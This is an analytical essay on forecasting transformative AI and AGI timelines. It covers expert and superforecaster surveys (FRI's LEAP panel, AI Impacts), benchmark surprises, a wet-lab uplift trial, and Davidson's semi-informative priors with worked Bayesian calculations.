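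FRI had also asked how AI matching the virologists would affect the risk of an epidemic. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose, and a 1.5% chance if AI matched the virologists by early 2026. A single person holding both views could have given that condition at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% already makes up the full 0.3%. Once she learned the condition was true, she should have raised her forecast to 1.5%, multiplying her odds by about five.

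A later survey gives some reason to doubt that people made this change. After the test result was public, FRI surveyed another 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that this group's median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. These were different respondents, so we can't say that anyone failed to update as they had said they would. But like FRI's debates, the survey suggests that people may predict their own changes of mind poorly.

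The new survey was about a randomised trial that tested whether AI could help novices do laboratory work. The organisation Active Site gave 153 people eight weeks to attempt a set of tasks. Some participants could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. If the groups were about equal in size, five people completed all three without AI and four did so with it.

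With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI, but AI clearly helped much less than most forecasters had expected. The result applies only to models from mid-2025. The superforecasters, who had been the most surprised by AI's benchmark scores in the tournament, came closest this time, with a median forecast of 16% for the AI group. The virologists knew the science but were further off in predicting how well beginners would do, with a median of 40%.

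FRI then showed respondents the results and asked again about the risk of an outbreak. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also report that the forecasts moved closer together. Respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, so some of this agreement may have come from conformity.

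### Do early scores mean that transformative AI is near?

AI systems did well on benchmarks years earlier than forecasters expected, so TAI may also arrive earlier than they expect. The strength of this inference depends on why a forecaster expected TAI to be late. Someone who chose 2060 for the tournament's "advanced AI" because she thought the abilities these benchmarks test were decades away has good reason to choose an earlier date. The benchmark results matter much less to someone who expected the abilities but doubted that they would transform the economy.

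Suppose a forecaster thinks there was a 60% chance of scores rising this fast if TAI is coming by 2070, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The Bayes factor is 3, so if she began at the superforecasters' 3.8% for TAI by 2070, she should move to about 11%. If she instead puts the chance without TAI by 2070 at 50%, the factor is only 1.2 and she should move to 4.5%. The 60%, 20% and 50% are made up, but they show that the disagreement is about how likely benchmark scores were to rise this fast if TAI was still a long way off.

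There are good reasons to think it would happen often. Epoch AI points out that benchmark tasks tend to be "clean", with quick feedback and few things happening at once, whereas real AI research may involve millions of lines of code. Companies also train their models to do well on popular tests. Much of the gain on MATH in 2023 came from researchers who adapted GPT-4 specifically to mathematics. A commenter on Steinhardt's first report observed that scores on a new benchmark can rise steeply soon after its release. The commenter's example was LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Someone who had checked how earlier benchmarks fared might have been less surprised by MATH, and would then have less reason to change her view of TAI.

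People can therefore agree about benchmarks and disagree about TAI by decades. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a forecaster who expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. They disagree largely about how much to infer from benchmark progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly says that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. The laboratory trial fits this description well.

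The best reply is that AI revenue has grown much faster than even enthusiasts expected. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together have annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. It was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from the correct figure would have reached only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Companies don't usually pay for test scores, so this growth is better evidence of usefulness than another benchmark.

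Revenue of $30 billion is still weak evidence that AI is transforming the economy. It is about 0.03% of world output, and firms may pay for tools they are only trying out. Five more years of 4.8-fold growth would take the figure to about $77 trillion, most of what the world now produces. Growth must therefore slow well before then unless AI transforms the economy, and we can't tell from one year's revenue which will happen. Respondents also overestimated the public reaction. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

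Benchmark results have not always exceeded forecasts. Epoch AI's respondents expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. They were nearly as close on RE-Bench, which measures performance on open-ended machine learning problems, though their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. But in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, an experienced forecaster, wrote that her January 2026 forecast of the length of software task AI could complete half the time already looked too conservative by early March.

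A forecaster who has repeatedly underestimated AI's abilities should expect to do so again, and should bring her dates for those abilities forward before the next surprise. She has less reason to bring forward her date for 15% economic growth, and that reason comes more from revenue and trials of practical work than from test scores. Many people would also give higher estimates of danger if they believed progress would be faster, but not as high as those of the most worried people. In FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of a deadly global catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid by 2030.

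## Repeated surveys of experts and forecasters, 2016 to 2026

Only repeated surveys of the same forecasters can show whether they moved their dates for advanced AI earlier as surprises accumulated. Most surveys of AI experts use new respondents each time, so a change in the answers may only reflect a change in who responded. The wording of the question also affects the answers, and in the longest-running series it has shifted the date by more than any event has.

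### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at the main machine learning conferences several times since 2016. Grace and colleagues reported the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the surveys of 2022 and 2023 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Some respondents forecast when machines, without human help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others, chosen at random, forecast when the same would be true of every occupation. These are the dates by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance:

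| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations therefore shouldn't be later than the date for tasks, yet in 2023 it was 69 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual need have given inconsistent answers, but random assignment should have made the two groups roughly alike.

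Question order may explain part of the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and for a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. A person who has just named such a job will have it in mind when asked about all occupations. People may also doubt that a machine could ever be a judge or a priest, whatever tasks it can perform.

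A smaller effect is that researchers gave later dates when asked how likely the machines were within a fixed number of years than when asked for the year in which that likelihood would reach a fixed level.

Changes over time are easier to trust if the wording stays the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier, so the change was in the same direction under both wordings. From 2016 to 2022, the date for tasks had moved by only one year, and the date for occupations had moved 26 years later.

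The surveys don't really show the consistent shift towards earlier dates that Sarma and colleagues describe. In the first survey in their series, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, respondents gave roughly a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by the middle of the century. The 2016 survey gave a later date, and the 2023 survey roughly returned to mid-century. Müller and Bostrom had used an easier standard, machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person, so the series may contain only one clear change, after ChatGPT.

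A survey in late 2019 suggests that researchers' forecasts had changed little since 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the results. The survey included people who had answered in 2016, apparently the first time anyone had asked the same people again for forecasts of AI progress. The combined forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 2060, and researchers contacted for the first time held views similar to those of the 2016 respondents.

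Forecasts also depend on the share of tasks that AI must be able to do. For *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks that people are paid for. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of 90% of tasks within 25 years and of 99% within 50 years, so raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the expected time. Respondents also judged that AI could already do 21.5% of paid tasks in 2018. Many people would have disputed that figure, so some disagreement about future AI probably comes from disagreement about what AI can already do.

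People at a meeting devoted to human-level AI gave earlier and less uncertain dates than people at the two general conferences.

### A panel that answers every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids one of these problems by surveying the same people each time. FRI launched it in June 2025 and plans to survey the panel every month for at least three years. Each survey, or wave, has five or six questions.

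*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves. The 339 experts who completed at least one were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. FRI looked for the kind of expert a government would consult, such as highly cited researchers, staff of leading AI companies and professors at well-known economics departments.

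LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters $1,000, with further prizes for accuracy and well-written explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. This is far less time than participants in FRI's debates spent on a single question, but more than people spend on most surveys. LEAP gives its panelists background facts and past data but doesn't try to persuade them, so any change in their answers reflects events, further thought, or what they read and heard elsewhere.

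FRI's main lists contained 4,013 experts, and 280 of them, about 7%, completed a survey. The rest of the 339 were recruited in other ways, such as through recommendations from colleagues. People connected with effective altruism made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of the initial invitees, while staff of the top AI companies made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the answers of under-represented groups and found that the main results hardly changed. This suggests that imbalances in the characteristics they recorded had little effect on the results. Within each group, though, the people who agreed to answer monthly questions about AI may already have thought it unusually important, and reweighting can't correct for that.

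Economists and employees of AI companies on the panel gave similar forecasts, even though economists have a reputation for doubting dramatic claims about AI and AI company employees for believing them. Across 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 differences were statistically significant, against about 20 expected by chance, so most of the disagreement was within each profession. Individuals were also unsure of their own answers. Where panelists gave a range as well as a central forecast, about half of the total variation came from the width of those ranges and half from differences between people.

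That second figure is relevant to how easily the panelists could be persuaded. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, but gave a 25% chance that the share would be 9% or lower and a 25% chance that it would be above 28%. Someone with a range that wide can accept a lot of new evidence without having to admit a mistake.

### Nine months of change

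In its first wave, FRI asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists divided 100% among the levels.

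FRI repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026, about nine months later. Among the experts and superforecasters, 264 people answered both times, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports how their expected levels changed:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

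The experts' rise of 0.20 is equivalent to moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level, or 10 points up by two. The superforecasters' rise is equivalent to moving 39 points up by one level. The gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from AI was slightly lower after four months of contact with experts. Here, with no opponents to argue with, the superforecasters moved to the experts' original position on AI's importance, while the experts moved a little higher.

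The share of matched experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century" by 2026.

Individual answers moved in both directions, which these averages don't show. About 74% of the 264 participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% (roughly 40 people) went up by more than a level and 11% (roughly 29) went down by more than that. A full level is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so the informed people who went down either became much less impressed by AI during those nine months or never had a firm view.

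Sarma and colleagues suggest that asking the same people again may help separate real updates from noise, but two rounds are not enough. If FRI had asked the question twice in one week, the difference would have shown how much people's answers vary for no reason. FRI also publishes the panel's results, so superforecasters could see that experts expected more from AI and may have adjusted towards them. That would be reasonable, but it would mean that the two groups did not reach their 2026 agreement independently.

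Levels 9 and 10 together come closest to the definition of TAI, because Murphy and colleagues describe Level 9 as including the Industrial Revolution. Experts gave these levels a combined 32% in the first wave and 35% in the repeat, where superforecasters gave them 31.5%. The experts' figures come from everyone who answered each wave, so they don't track individuals exactly. Taken at face value, the experts' change multiplies the odds by about 1.14, as a very weak piece of evidence would.

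The 31.5% is much higher than the 3.8% that superforecasters gave for TAI by 2070 after the 2022 tournament, but that survey defined TAI as economic growth above 15% in a year. LEAP's panelists don't seem to expect growth near that rate even from a very important technology. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Most panelists who likened AI to the Industrial Revolution presumably meant that it would change how people live and work, not that output would double every five years.

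### What the panel's dates for AGI imply

The same wave was the first to include questions about AGI. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they would expect this to happen if it did.

Under FRI's definition, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the announcement gives a different definition, a system that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is harder in one respect, since the best human is well above the 90th percentile, but it doesn't mention cost.

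The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

These dates are easy to misread. The experts did not give AGI a 50% chance by 2050, because they first set aside a 20% chance that it would not come this century. The chance of AGI by a given year is the chance that it comes before 2100 multiplied by the chance that it has come by that year if so:

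*P(AGI by 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%*

The experts also gave years for two other points in the distribution, which makes it possible to fill in more of their forecast:

| By the end of | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the headline date. For superforecasters, the overall chance is 40% by 2047. Both results are approximate because they come from multiplying medians.

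In 2022, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. A rise from 20.5% to the 2026 figure of 40% multiplies the odds by about 2.6. The comparison is rough because the respondents differ, and because Bostrom could reach his verdict long before or long after a majority of 300 experts. LEAP's definition is also demanding, since it limits cost and requires AGI to cover every office occupation, and that should have lowered the 2026 figure. If the 2022 participants had an easier standard in mind, superforecasters' odds may really have risen by a factor of more than 2.6.

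Superforecasters' probability of AGI this century barely changed, from 74.8% in 2022 to 80% in 2026, but they seem to have moved some of it from the second half of the century to the first. Their date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts' date in the tournament, and is three years earlier in LEAP.

The experts' answers on AGI don't fit easily with their answers on Silver's scale. They gave a 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as a technology of the millennium by 2040, but only about 20% for AGI by 2039. They may think AI can transform society before it meets FRI's standard for AGI. The gap may also reflect how the answers were combined. The 35% is an average, which a minority of very high answers can pull up, while the 20% comes from medians, which don't depend on how high those answers are. FRI used averages for the scale because each person's probabilities have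 to add up to 100%, and medians don't preserve that. Both explanations probably contribute, but someone looking for the panel's probability of near-term TAI could quote either figure, and one is almost twice the other.

The Forecasting Research Institute did not repeat the AGI question in its next two waves, which asked about AI's risks and benefits. In another reversal of the usual order, superforecasters in the wave on risks gave a higher chance than experts, 70% against 62%, that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. This forecast is about harm rather than AGI's arrival, and the harm is far smaller than the catastrophes in the tournament. Still, the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction in 2022 evidently did not come from a belief that AI would be harmless.

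### Forecasts that lasted a few weeks

AI progress quickly exceeded some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

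A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means the model solved five. When FRI asked the question, each of the four leading models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts' forecast of 14% corresponds to about two problems, three fewer than the model solved. If we treat the 15 problems as a sample of similar ones, a score of 5 out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The forecast for 2030 was still too low, since the question resolves on the best score achieved, but the size of the error is weak evidence of how much AI had improved.

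The second example is METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. At a success rate of 80%, the record was 1.5 hours when Wave 8 opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That passed the public's forecast and came close to the other two with more than seven months left in the year.

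METR published a new measurement of a model that already existed, so AI's abilities did not double in the 18 days between the start of the survey and the announcement. The result is better evidence of how out of date the panel's starting figure was than of how fast AI progressed in May.

The panel's forecasts for later years are harder to defend. The median expert gave a 50% chance that some model would reach eight hours by 2030. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 would mean a doubling about every seven months, but going from there to eight hours by 2030 would mean a doubling only every two and a half years or longer. Unless the two medians come from people with quite different views, the experts expected rapid progress for the rest of 2026 and then an abrupt slowdown. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which requires a much milder slowdown.

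Forecasters who expect a slowdown may have good reasons. But we would see the same pattern if they extended the trend only as far as they could picture it, then relied on a vague sense that such things take time. In that case, their dates for AGI, which are even further off, would rest mostly on that vague sense.

Resolution rules can hide this kind of surprise. In June 2026 the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The directive didn't count toward the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models.

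### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's best-known early result turned out to be a misreading of its own question. FRI had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can outdo any human software engineer and compress years of research into days or weeks. Murphy and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

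But the survey had asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability, since a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote doesn't have a 55% chance of winning.

A forecaster's best prediction of the average share works like this:

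*expected share for "rapid" = sum over possible futures of (chance of that future × share of panelists who would call it rapid)*

Suppose one panelist gives a 20% chance to a future that 75% of the panel would call rapid, and an 80% chance to one that only 10% would call rapid. She should answer that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid (0.20 × 75% + 0.80 × 10%). Another panelist is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of her colleagues to wrongly call it rapid. She should give the same answer, even though the first panelist sees a 20% chance that most of the panel will recognise rapid progress and she sees none.

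The expected share equals the probability only if all the panelists would agree on which scenario had come true, whatever happened. The less they would agree, the more the expected shares reflect disagreement about what happened rather than uncertainty about the future.

FRI chose this design because nobody can measure which scenario came closest, but anyone can count votes, which makes it possible to pay people for accuracy. One co-author at first defended reporting the shares as probabilities, arguing that crowds tend to judge such things well. By early December, FRI had changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The later question about AGI avoids the problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

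A second problem remains after the correction, which is that even the slow scenario includes progress in AI. AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. A panelist who expected less had to choose "slow" as the nearest option. Yet the paper summarised the scenario as progress levelling off near current abilities. When critics raised this, the author replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. If experts can't agree on whether the scenario describes the present, they are not all answering the same question when they forecast whether it will describe 2030.

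In LEAP's fifth wave, FRI asked the panel when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that FRI's blog post about the results left out qualifications that are in the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its advice to read the full report is sound for anyone using LEAP's numbers.

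### Forecasters who publish their own dates

People who forecast AGI in public have changed direction more than once, unlike the panel, which drifted slowly upward. In 2023 and 2024, most of those who published more than one date moved it earlier. During 2025 many moved it later, including the Metaculus crowd, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the forecasters Peter Wildeford, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, was a rare exception who moved his date earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, several well-known forecasters revised their dates, all to earlier ones.

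Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. They now publish regular updates to their forecasts with the AI Futures Project (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The milestone is reached when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This comes well before AI that can do every kind of office work, so the date isn't comparable with LEAP's 2050.

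Their stated reasons included a switch to a new version of METR's time horizon data and the addition of newly tested models. Forecasts that depend so directly on this data will move whenever METR revises it. If several forecasters rely on the same data, their shared shift in early 2026 is closer to one update than to many independent ones.

Moving later in 2025 and earlier in 2026 is consistent with the rule that a forecast should equal the average of the forecasts that might later replace it, since progress can fall short of expectations one year and exceed them the next. But large swings in both directions suggest that forecasters may be giving each year's news too much weight. If a date moves two years later and then two years earlier, at least some of the evidence behind the first move turned out to be misleading.

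Some of the swings may also come from shifting definitions. The same person may mean an automated programmer in one forecast and a replacement for all remote workers in the next. The Metaculus question has fixed wording, but the group of people answering it changes over time, so its median can move even if nobody changes their mind.

LEAP has the opposite weakness, because its matched answers on AI's importance come from only two dates, summer 2025 and spring 2026. If panelists became more doubtful in the autumn and more impressed in the new year, as the public forecasters did, the survey would show only the net change. The small change of 0.20 could therefore mean that experts barely reacted to the news, or that they reacted strongly twice, in opposite directions.

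## A starting probability from the history of AI research

People who hear a forecast of transformative AI often feel that it is too wild, even when they can't find a flaw in the argument. In 2021 Karnofsky tried to work out what this reaction means. He was defending his own estimates, which gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060.

Karnofsky suggests that people who call a claim "too wild" usually mean that it looks very unlikely when viewed in some simple way. The simple view is relevant even though it may leave a lot out. Someone who says college will be obsolete in ten years has to deal with the fact that it has been far from obsolete for hundreds of years. A presidential candidate who promises to bring both parties together has to explain why she would succeed when others made the same promise and partisanship kept getting worse.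 In each case, the simple view provides a prior probability that the advocate's evidence has to overcome.

Stated this way, the reaction is open to argument, because a sceptic has to say which simple view she has in mind. She might think that very few centuries can be the most important one, that the economy has grown steadily for generations, that people have overhyped AI before, or that researchers have been trying to build TAI for decades without success. The last view is the easiest to turn into a number.

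### Laplace's rule applied to AI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did the calculation for Open Philanthropy, where he and Karnofsky both worked. He defines AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which most people treat as the start of AI research. Each year she learns only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability she should give to AGI by 2036.

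Laplace's sunrise rule gives a quick estimate if we treat each year without AGI as a sunrise. By the end of 2020 there had been *n* = 64 such years, so the chance of another was (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 65/66. The chance of 16 more in a row was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%. That leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

The same rule gives implausibly high probabilities when applied to 1956. Before any evidence comes in, it puts the chance of success at 50% in the first year of work and 91% in the first ten. The answer also depends on how we divide up time. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% if we count in two-year periods and 99% if we count in months.

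Davidson points out that the rule leaves out the well-known fact that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Its starting probability is far too high, and 64 failures are not enough to correct it.

### Starting from a lower chance of success

He therefore replaces Laplace's 50% with a lower first-trial probability, *p*, the chance of success in the first year of effort. Let *b* = 1/*p* − 1. We can think of *b* as a number of failures that we imagine happened before the work began. Laplace's rule imagines one. After *n* real failures:

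*chance that next year fails too = (b + n) ÷ (b + n + 1)*

To find the chance that the next *m* years all fail, we multiply *m* of these fractions together. Each denominator cancels with the next numerator, leaving (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + *m*). So:

*chance of success within the next m years = m ÷ (b + n + m)*

Davidson's central value for *p* is 1/300, which makes *b* 299. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of AGI in the next 16 years, by 2036, is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%.

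A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model on the forum LessWrong, objected that AI research had no clear "first trial" and called the resulting prior useless. The first point is fair, but the model doesn't need a clear first trial. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to giving a project like this a 25% chance of success in its first 100 years and a 50% chance in its first 299. People can have reasonable opinions about those figures without identifying a first trial in 1957.

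The formula also shows how little the failures so far should lower the estimate. If *p* is 1/300 and nobody had yet tried, a 16-year effort would have a 5.1% chance of success. Sixty-four failures reduce that only to 4.2%. If *p* is 1/1000, they reduce it from 1.6% to 1.5%. They make a big difference only to someone who began extremely optimistic. For example, a follower of Laplace's rule would go from 94% to 20%.

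Decades of failure are therefore a poor argument for a very low probability. In this model, with work starting in 1956, a forecaster who at the end of 2020 gave AGI less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2036 must have started with *b* above 1,500. That means she thought at the outset that AGI would more likely than not take more than 1,500 years. Her view may be defensible, but it can't have come from the failures, because she held it before they happened.

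### The calculation for 2026

If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failed years, with ten left until 2036. The formula then gives these chances:

| First-trial probability | By 2036, as of end of 2020 | By 2036, as of end of 2026 | By 2060, as of end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 32% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | 22% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 17% |
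| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

At *p* = 1/300, the chance by 2036 has fallen from 4.2% to 2.6%, almost entirely because there are fewer years left. The chance for the next year has hardly changed, from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370.

The woman in isolation knows nothing else about the last six years, including the release of ChatGPT. This makes the 2.6% a poor forecast but a suitable prior, because a forecaster can then count what AI systems have done since 2020 as evidence without counting it twice.

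### Counting researchers and computation

A calendar year may be the wrong unit for a trial, since we might expect more progress in a year when more people work on the problem. Davidson tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He assumed that his probability of 1/300 suited a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI was growing much faster, with the number of peer-reviewed papers rising about 11% a year over two decades.

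At that rate, each calendar year contains about two and a half times as many 1% steps as he would expect in a typical field. In the formula, the 64 past years count as about 159 and the 16 future years as about 40, so the chance by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. Faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances, so if growth has been steady since 1956, the chance by 2036 can't exceed 20%, however fast that growth is.

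His other measure was the largest amount of computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. To use it, he had to estimate how much computation was equivalent to a given amount of research. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. Total research effort had roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

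The result then depends on future spending. GPT-3, the largest system in 2020, cost about $4.6 million to train. If the most expensive training run by 2036 costs $100 million, the chance of AGI by then is 7%, and if it costs $100 billion, the chance is 13%. Rough comparisons with the computation done by human brains and by evolution gave higher probabilities, partly because their starting point is much later. His central figure for this measure was 15%.

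For his overall estimate, Davidson gave 30% of the weight to each of the three measures and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then adjusted the weights according to how well each view had predicted no AGI by 2020. The result was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, ranging from 1% to 18% depending on the inputs. He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if no AGI had appeared by 2025. That figure still relies on his 2021 projections of research and spending, so it is not a full update.

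The start date makes little difference when *p* is low. With *p* at 1/300 and calendar years as trials, starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, gives 4.8% for 2036. Starting in 1945, the year of the first digital computer, gives 4.1%. The start date matters more when *p* is higher. With *p* at 1/50, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the probability from 12% to 19%.

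The starting probability falls to 0.2% if the count begins in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. But this assumes that a year in the Bronze Age was as likely to produce AGI as a year in the twentieth century. Davidson corrected for this by weighting earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress. The years from 5000 BC to 1956 then count as 139 to 220 modern years, which brings the probability back up to about 3%.

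### What this does to the burden of proof

Karnofsky concluded from these results that his own forecasts did not face an enormous burden of proof. We can check this with Bayes factors. Raising Davidson's 8% for 2036 to 10% takes evidence with a factor of only 1.3. Davidson's central estimate for 2060 was about 13%, and raising that to 50% takes a factor of 6.7. Reaching 50% would take a factor of 32 from the low end of his 2060 range (3%) and a factor of 3 from the high end (25%).

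"Not enormous" seems right for the central estimates, but a factor of 6.7 still requires real evidence about AI beyond the field's youth and rapid growth. The 13% starting probability already accounts for both, so citing the rise in researchers or spending as a reason to move higher would count that growth twice.

All of this also depends on Davidson's choice of 1/300. Changing that value from 1/3000 to 1/50 raises the chance by 2036 by a factor of more than 20.

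### Which past cases should count?

Davidson got his values for *p* from four reference classes:

| Reference class | What he inferred | Value of *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least a 3% chance of success in 100 years; cautious estimate 25% | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300 |
| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten attempts, of which fewer than 0.5 should succeed in a decade | Below 1/100 |
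| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures solved per year | About 1/170 |

He thought the class at the top was the best, and he listed 11 successes from it, with a median completion time of 75 years. A list of successes doesn't show how many similar projects failed, so his cautious probability estimate is much lower than a 75-year median would suggest. The conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), the choice of classes makes a very large difference to the final answer.

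A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post announcing Davidson's work, said the same prior should then apply to other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading or extending lifespans faster than people age. This is a useful test because a method that gave every grand project a good chance of success would predict several technological revolutions per decade, which is more than we see. Davidson tries to guard against this with the limit in the second row of the table, though he puts little trust in its exact value. Mind reading should also get a lower *p* than AGI unless a field of similar size has made it a central aim.

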